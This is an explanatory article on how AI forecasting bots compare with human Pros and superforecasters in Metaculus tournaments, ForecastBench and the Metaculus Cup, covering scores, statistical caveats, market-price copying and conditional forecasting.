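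The bots improved by 13.7 points from that average by spring (standard error 3.1). This change is smaller, but the evidence for it is slightly stronger (p of about 0.00001) because it uses four seasons of data instead of one. Combining the two 2026 seasons in the same way gives the bots a score of −1.0 (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 2.1).

Small changes in score between seasons can easily mislead. When the bots' score rose from −11.3 to −8.9 at the end of 2024, Metaculus announced in the title of its report that the bots were closing the gap. That change was only a third of its standard error, and the Pros' lead more than doubled over the next two quarters.

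Partial results within a season are even less reliable. In September 2024, when some of the first season's questions were still unresolved, Metaculus found two bots ahead of the Pros' median forecast. The better of the two ranked only 40th against other bots, and the confidence interval for its score against the Pros ran from −14 to 28. By the end of the season, the Pros had beaten all 34 bots that answered more than half of the shared questions.

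In July 2024, Metaculus asked its users whether the winning bot in any of its quarterly AI benchmarking tournaments would beat the pooled Pros before Q3 2025 (*Will the winning bot in any Quarterly AI Benchmarking tournament beat the...*, 2024). The 42 people who answered put the chance at 19%, and the question resolved No. This was a harder test than the team comparison, because a single bot had to beat the pooled Pros. The best single bot still fell short of that in spring 2026.

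### What the bots got wrong in 2024

The bots of 2024 had several weaknesses. In the first season, covered by Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, the bot team overestimated how likely events were. Events it gave about a 29% chance happened only 12% of the time.

By the next quarter, the bot facing the Pros was well calibrated but still lost. Software engineer Phil Godzin built the bot, called pgodzinai. Metaculus attributed the loss to weaker discrimination, which is a forecaster's average probability on questions that resolved Yes minus their average on questions that resolved No. The Pros scored 44 percentage points and pgodzinai scored 26, compared with 36 for the Pros and 21 for the bots in the first season.

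A bot maker can correct poor calibration with a formula such as Platt scaling, but better discrimination requires better information or better reasoning. In 2024, bots often had poor information. For example, pgodzinai gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of the year, working from a market value of $1.2 trillion. The Pros knew the real figure was $3.6 trillion and gave 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points from its factual error.

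The bots also gave inconsistent forecasts on related questions. For example, the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies is above $1.5 trillion must equal the chance that it is between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion plus the chance that it is above $2 trillion. On average, the Pros' forecasts for the two parts added up to 1.02 times their forecast for the whole, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. Godzin thought that much of pgodzinai's success came from giving related questions to the language model together, so that it could keep its answers consistent.

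### Stronger models

The clearest sign of progress among the bots is the falling rank of a Metac Bot that Metaculus has run with GPT-4o, almost unchanged, since the first season. It ranked 4th of 55 bots in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2.

The GPT-4o bot is an imperfect measure of the other bots' progress because OpenAI adjusted the model during that time, Metaculus changed the bot's news service, and the bot had to start answering numeric and multiple-choice questions. A similar bot using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 13th to 42nd, then did relatively better, placing 34th and 54th in larger fields. Still, the GPT-4o bot's fall is steep, and Metaculus treats it as evidence that the other bots were getting better.

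But the Pros' lead did not shrink during those four quarters. Metaculus suggests that the Pros were improving too. The Pros it asked said that learning to work as a team and adopting one another's forecasting habits had helped them more than AI tools. If the Pros kept improving after mid-2025, the bots must have improved by more than the change in the gap.

Metaculus estimates that frontier models gain about 0.9 points a month. The midpoints of Q2 2025 and spring 2026 are a little over nine months apart, so at that rate better models would account for roughly 8 of the 18.78 points. The other 10 or so would have to come from better scaffolds, stronger entrants, changes in the tournament and luck.

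### Better scaffolds

Metaculus's main evidence that scaffolds have improved is the rank of its best standard Metac Bot, which uses only a simple scaffold. If other bots overtake that bot, the code their makers wrote may be the reason.

| Season | Best standard Metac Bot | Position in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | Top 7% |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 | Top 14% |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 | Top 2% |
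| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 | Top 2% |
| Autumn 2025 | 14th of 134 | Top 10% |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 | Top 10% |

The best Metac Bot's real decline came between Q2 and autumn 2025, when it dropped from 2nd to 14th. The later drop to 18th only reflects the larger field. The best Metac Bot had also been further down the field in late 2024, before anyone was talking about a breakthrough in scaffolds.

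Part of the change in autumn may have come from the models that bot makers used. Most makers avoided OpenAI's o1 in Q1 2025 and its o3 in Q2 because of the cost. Metaculus ran both, so its simple bots had a better model than most of their rivals. By autumn, nearly all the makers who answered Metaculus's survey used frontier models, so its bots no longer had this advantage. In spring, the best Metac Bot used GPT-5.1 while many successful makers used GPT-5.4, so some bots may have beaten it because of a newer model rather than better code.

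Ranks also depend on who enters. In spring, 111 bots came from outside Metaculus, compared with 54 in Q2 2025. A larger field is more likely to include an excellent or lucky bot. The ranking compares bots only with one another, so it can't show how their performance against the Pros changed.

Comparisons between bots with the same model are better evidence. In the autumn, the best scaffolded bots led a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points. Earlier, in Q1 2025, a hobbyist's bot called twsummerbot finished 8th using only GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, according to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*. The plain GPT-4o bot finished 44th, second to last. So a good scaffold could already make a big difference in early 2025, at least with a weak model.

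The make-up of the bot team also changed. Five of its ten members were Metac Bots in Q1 2025, three in Q2 2025, and none in spring 2026.

Models given a single prompt also seem to have stayed well behind the Pros. In May 2026, Metaculus put the best model on its leaderboard about 16 points behind them. It extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that such models would catch up around June 2027. But the bot team was only 1.25 points behind in spring. Pooling explains only a few points of that difference, since the best single bot was 4.51 points behind. The leaderboard uses other questions and a different scoring method, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the code bot makers write now matters a lot.

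It may not be possible to neatly separate the effects of better models and better scaffolds. Metaculus says that language models have become much better at using scaffolds since autumn 2025. A scaffolding program that lets a model choose its own searches is of little use if the model chooses badly, but the same program may work well a year later with a better model. Separating the two effects would require running an old and a new model, each with and without the same scaffold, on the same questions.

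### How the tournament itself changed

The bots and the Pros were not the only things that changed between seasons.

| Season | Bots | Prizes | Question types | Bot team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 55 | $30,000 | Yes/no | Nine bots |
| Q4 2024 | 44 | $30,000 | Yes/no | One bot |
| Q1 2025 | 45 | $30,000 | Yes/no, numeric, multiple choice | Ten bots |
| Q2 2025 | 96 | $30,000 | Same | Ten bots |
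| Spring 2026 | 173 | $50,000 | Same | Ten bots |
| Summer 2026 | 274 | $50,000 | Same | Ten bots |

The 2024 scores are the hardest to compare with the rest. Metaculus chose the size of the bot team that year by checking which size would have scored best on the bot-only questions. In Q4, a single bot scored 29.0 on Metaculus's scale, two bots scored 28.4 and ten scored 26.3, so pgodzinai faced the Pros alone because of a 0.6-point difference. Metaculus also deliberately picked slightly harder questions for the bots and Pros to share that quarter. It chose the shared questions by hand in Q1 2025 to cover a range of subjects, and has drawn them at random since Q2 2025.

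Metaculus also gave logically related questions less weight in 2024. Each question in a group of N had a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three questions about the same quantity had a weight of 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. Since 2025, every shared question has had full weight.

The move to three question types probably explains some of the bots' decline in early 2025. These are their scores by type in the seasons for which Metaculus has published them:

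| Season | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 | −37.5 | −8.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 | −32.9 | −23.2 |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 | −5.0 | +3.5 (continuous only) |

The bots scored about the same on yes/no questions in Q1 2025 as they did in 2024, when all the questions were yes/no. Multiple-choice questions caused most of the drop in their overall score.

The smaller share of multiple-choice questions accounts for little more than one point of the later narrowing. With spring's proportions of each question type, the bots' Q2 2025 score would have been −18.7 instead of −20.0.

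Some of the bots' improvement on numeric questions may come from fixing a mistake in the prompt. In Q2 2025, the standard prompt did not give the Metac Bots the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions, and three of those bots were on the team. Metaculus later improved the prompt. For spring, Metaculus also lowered the maximum probability a bot could put on one narrow step of a numeric range from 59% to 20%, the limit that already applied to people on the website. This put the bots at a disadvantage compared with earlier rounds, because it made it harder to gain points from forecasts with narrow spikes.

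The move from quarters to four-month seasons probably matters less than it appears to, because new questions opened over only 14 weeks in spring, about as long as a quarter, although some did not resolve until May. The Pros had three days for each question in spring, up from two in 2025, which should have helped them.

The larger field and prizes probably helped the bot team. Its ten members were chosen from 96 bots in Q2 2025 and from 173 in spring. Even if the average bot had not improved, the best ten from a larger field would usually be better. This is a real improvement in the best forecasts available from bots, but it doesn't show that the technology advanced by the same amount.

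### Whether the questions brought the teams together

The gap may also have narrowed because the questions changed. In 2024, Metaculus tried to avoid questions for which a bot could easily find a similar forecast on another site or work one out from market prices. For spring 2026, it planned to take most questions from its public site. If both teams can find the same betting odds, they will tend to give similar answers, and the gap will shrink even if the bots' reasoning has not improved. Very easy questions have the same effect, because both teams give the outcome a probability close to 100%.

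The teams agreed more in 2026. The standard deviation of the head-to-head scores, derived from Metaculus's confidence intervals, averaged about 50 points in the first four seasons. It was 18 in spring 2026 and 32 in summer.

If the bots' disadvantage had shrunk only in proportion to the standard deviation, starting from the early average of −14.9, their score would have been −14.9 × 18/50 = −5.4 in spring and −14.9 × 32/50 = −9.5 in summer. The actual scores were −1.25 and −0.26. Both predictions lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, though spring's only just does.

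Closer agreement could account for much of the improvement in spring, but it doesn't explain summer well, when the teams disagreed more and the Pros still gained almost nothing from their disagreements. The closer agreement in spring may itself be a sign of progress, because bots that find the right facts will reach the same conclusions as the Pros more often.

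## What other comparisons of humans and AI find

AI has also come close to the best human forecasters outside FutureEval. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Bots have also finished near the top of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to the public. The Pros are still well ahead on Metaculus's model leaderboard, but it covers only plain language models with a simple prompt.

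### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes/no questions. Half are market questions, which the institute takes from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket. One was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. The other half are data questions, which software generates from templates and from databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia.

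On market questions, the institute gives forecasters the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. AI systems on the main leaderboard can also use search, custom code and any mix of models.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, while AI systems answer new ones every two weeks. The institute therefore has to correct for differences in difficulty, which it does by subtraction:

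adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question

For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If that price is 70% and the event happens, the market's score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, so their adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market.

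Data questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how well all the entrants did, adjusting for their performance on other questions. These estimates are comparable across rounds only if some entrants took part in several rounds. The institute drops ageing models from the calculation, so comparisons with 2024 become less reliable over time.

The institute then converts the result to an index:

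index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty))

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The economics writer Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that someone would score 68.9, for example, by giving a 68.9% chance to each event in a list of events that all happened.

### The July 2026 parity finding

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead of AI in October 2025. Their Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A straight-line projection had AI matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper contrasted two earlier guesses about when AI would match top forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years,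 and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

The parity claim comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI had the best AI system in July, and its bot also came sixth in FutureEval's full spring tournament. The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters' median forecast, and the one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

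If Google DeepMind's system were exactly as good as the superforecasters, it would fall at least that far behind them about one time in seven. The gap is therefore consistent with either equal skill or a real human lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, as did an anonymous entry. No AI system had done this before. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often depend on judgement about unusual events. On data questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking of systems with at least 225 resolved data questions. AI's earlier success on these questions isn't surprising, because language models are well suited to looking up figures and calculating base rates.

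By the autumn, superforecasters and the best specialised AI systems had almost identical overall scores, which Harford reports as 68.9 and 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the race "ended two years ago" for the humans. This is correct in the sense that ForecastBench's human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024.

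The institute also lists this weakness among its caveats, saying that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which were still being collected according to Harford's October article.

Good Judgment thinks a new round would only start the comparison over. Its more fundamental objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites randomised trials from Tetlock's research in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' forecasts, which gives them the benefit of averaging but not of the discussion that FutureEval's Pros have.

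In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the median member of the public. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), raised another problem by pointing out that so many AI systems enter that one will eventually pass the baseline by chance. Hundreds have now entered, so the top system's score probably includes some good luck. This matters less for the claim that several systems are close to the superforecasters.

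Good Judgment also cites FutureEval as evidence against the parity claim, noting that Metaculus's Pros had led every contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published as of July 2026. In the spring results, published in September, the lead shrank to 1.25 points.

### Whether anyone beats the market price

A forecaster who knows the market price can do well on market questions just by repeating it. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how common such copying is, using 423,396 forecasts on ForecastBench questions that had resolved by August. The scores on market questions are below, and the two figures for plain models are medians over many runs.

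| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's plain models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The plain models have no access to news, and without a market price they did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. With the price they improved a lot, but they would have done better still by repeating it as their forecast. Alur and colleagues found the same when they gave a market price to a model that couldn't search.

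Dominus then tested 527 entries one by one and found that 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) scored significantly better.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for the superforecasters and Cassi, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were always going to be the comparison group. It is weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's system for its high scores, and many of the questions behind those scores were also in Dominus's test.

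Dominus describes the headline result as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown, but the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. The test was therefore harder than the description suggests, and it doesn't rule out that some entrants improve on the price they are given. When asked about this choice, the institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools. An entrant with a search tool could look up the current price.

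The leading AI systems often make forecasts close to the market price. One anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. Two good forecasters will often agree, so this doesn't prove that the system copied the price. The superforecasters also had access to the price, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed "about right". Copying can't explain how Cassi and the superforecasters scored above the market, although luck might.

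Dominus found that the superforecasters' leaderboard index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts never changed. The index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and newer questions were harder. Scores from different dates are therefore not comparable. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' market score is imprecise, because only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Those 57 count for as much in the overall score as their 521 data questions.

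Dominus also checked whether the difficulty adjustment is unfair to either side. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, so a set with many such questions could inflate the score of whoever answered it. Reweighting the questions to remove this effect barely changed the superforecasters' adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Good Judgment's own comparisons

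Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently done better than the market on these decisions. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, for example, they gave a cut a 100% chance when the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%.

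The Federal Reserve makes about eight of these decisions a year, so the test covered only about 14. The September example is a single success, so it can't show whether such confidence was justified.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts from the day before November's election for 16 races. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where the result was still unknown. If the Republican won there, the superforecasters' lead would be slightly larger.

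The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and all three won. A single national swing towards the Democrats could have produced most of the superforecasters' advantage, so the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 unrelated questions would. No AI system took part, but the forecasters could discuss the races and update their forecasts until the last day, as Good Judgment says they should be able to. A contest that let AI systems do the same would be a good test of Good Judgment's case against ForecastBench.

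### The Metaculus Cup

People and bots answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, usually 50 to 60 in a season. Metaculus (2026) releases new ones each week and offers $5,000 in prizes. The best bot has placed higher each season:

| Season | Place of the best bot |
|---|---|
| Season reported in June 2025 | 25th |
| Summer 2025 | 8th |
| Autumn 2025 | 4th |
| Spring 2026 | 3rd |
| Summer 2026, on 20 August | 1st |

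The 25th-placed bot was one of Metaculus's own, built on OpenAI's o1. Bots from the startup Mantic came eighth and fourth. The eighth place, among 549 contestants, was the first time a bot had finished in the top ten, according to a press report quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In that report, Wilson warned that the sample was small and most contestants were amateurs.

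A bot from Preseen, another startup, came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In the standings of 20 August, about a week before the autumn season began, bots held five of the top ten places. The bot laertes was first, and cassi and Mantic's bot were fourth and fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, says these results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. In November, Alexander wrote that AI now equals or beats top human performance in the Cup, and cited an article The Economist published on 16 September.

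A bot's rank among all participants can overstate how well it did, because many people answer only some of the questions, which limits their totals. In spring, a Metac Bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%, but most of them had skipped questions. It also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group.

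Rankings also change a lot between seasons. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander found that two people and two bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again partway through summer. If 54 regular forecasters were all equally good, about two of the ten would repeat by luck, so four repeats suggest some real skill. Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to 40th. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer season and 95% that one would win before 2030.

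De Neufville writes that Preseen's bot read official results in Amharic for a question about an Ethiopian election, and for another question followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. A person with a job is unlikely to do that much research for each of 50 questions, so the Cup partly measures how much time people are willing to spend.

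Startups also report large profits from betting. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch, which gave Alexander access to its forecasting system, says it has beaten the stock market by 25%. Both companies sell forecasts and benefit from such stories, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to say so. Even if the figures are right, they may reflect speed more than accuracy. A program can check hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices and bet before anyone else notices.

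### The model leaderboard

On Metaculus's model leaderboard, the Pros scored 36.0 in June 2026, and the site's ordinary users apparently scored 22.4. The best language models were Claude Opus 4.5 at 19.5, Gemini 3 Pro at 18.0 and GPT-5.1 at 16.1. GPT-4o's score is fixed at zero. The Pros' lead of 16.5 points over the best model is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 60% chance and giving it 51%.

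The gap is much wider than in the team contest, mainly because these models have no custom scaffold. Alexander extended the trend among frontier models to July 2026 and added the nine months of progress that Metaculus thinks a good scaffold is worth. He estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 points, five behind the Pros. That is close to spring's best single bot, which trailed by 4.51 points.

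The leaderboard is also slow to change. A new model needs resolved questions before it has a reliable score, so the best model on the list is usually not the best one available. Metaculus explains that the Pros' score is a running average over all the questions that both people and bots have answered since it began running its bots. If the Pros have improved since 2024, as Metaculus suspects, their 36 points understate how good they are now.

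If Metaculus's projection holds, plain models will catch up with the Pros around the middle of 2027. But the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams. They think that much of the remaining error comes from unpredictable events and that people are already close to the best possible accuracy.

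Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about most things but has found no decisive argument against this prediction. The data so far fit both views, since a trend about to level off looks the same as one that will continue. If bots score several points above the Pros in 2027, the prediction will look wrong.

### Why the contests can disagree

The three contests that include custom AI systems differ in several ways that affect who comes out ahead:

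| | FutureEval team contest | ForecastBench | Metaculus Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ten Pros | 39 superforecasters | Anyone |
| Same questions for people and AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| What competes | A Pro team and a bot team | The superforecasters' median and single AI systems | Individuals |
| Market prices | Not supplied, but often easy to find | Supplied for market questions | Not supplied, but often easy to find |
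| Updating | Only the forecast at closing counts | None | Allowed |

The choice of opponent matters most in the Cup. A bot might beat every member of the public but lose to one Pro, or beat one Pro but lose to ten of them together. ForecastBench compares each AI system with a pooled forecast, which is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster. But an AI system can also pool the forecasts of several models, as Cassi's does, so calling it a single forecaster is a little misleading.

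Showing everyone the market price makes their scores more alike, because they all start from the same good forecast. It also makes it harder to tell how well an AI system would do without that price. A company that wants to know whether its own factory will open on time has no market to consult, so a high score on questions with a market price is a poor guide to how well AI would answer the company's question.

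Allowing updates could help either side. Bots can easily update their forecasts, while Good Judgment argues that its superforecasters are better at ignoring dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards expecting no more interest-rate rises. Good Judgment says its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. But Preseen's bot beat all the people in Market Pulse, Metaculus's contest on financial questions that requires repeated updates. Alexander guessed in July that, overall, bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

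Good Judgment says AI has not matched its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it describes that sample as small. It would like a new contest with regular updates, several question formats and time horizons, and topics chosen by decision-makers.

### Conditional forecasts

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens. According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, the systems of the time didn't seem to fully understand the idea of a conditional question. The people Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, but think AI is still worse than the best superforecasters at such questions. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a new experiment.

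FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts to customers. Prediction markets rarely do, partly because they have to refund every bet when the condition isn't met.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing between policies. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad at the time of an election, and that the winner has no effect on it:

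| Economy at the election | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 40% | 20% |

In this example, the chance of a bad economy a year later is 53% if the Democrats win and about 33% if they lose. Both forecasts are correct, but they differ only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, so a voter would be wrong to conclude that electing Democrats makes a bad economy more likely.

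One remedy is to make separate forecasts for a good and a bad starting economy, which removes the difference in this example. Real cases involve more than one such factor, and ten yes/no factors have 1,024 combinations. A team of people couldn't forecast that many, but a program could at moderate expense. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works.

The institute plans to test causal forecasts in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with an election. They could use the game to measure how much less accurate an AI system is on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones, though a system that predicts Freeciv well may not predict real economies well.

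### Long-range questions

Good Judgment noted in early 2026 that the ForecastBench questions resolved by then were mostly short-term and rich in data, while the longer-range ones had not yet resolved. FutureEval's questions reach less than five months ahead.

Alexander informally tried a longer-term question, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes and cost $8. This shows that the two systems can reach an answer a superforecaster finds reasonable, but not that any of the three is right. Three forecasters who relied on the same evidence about failed vaccines could all be wrong in the same way.

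Questions about AI itself are a partial exception because some have resolved, and forecasters have done poorly on them. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one in September. One such error could be bad luck, but underestimating progress every year suggests a bias.

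AI experts have sometimes done better than superforecasters on this subject. When Alexander asked how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, verified by cryptographic monitoring of data centres, FutureSearch's system gave a 1% chance and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander supports the campaign for such a treaty and did not accept the numbers, because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had been shown to forecast well. He also admitted that this was the first time their forecasts had seriously challenged his views.
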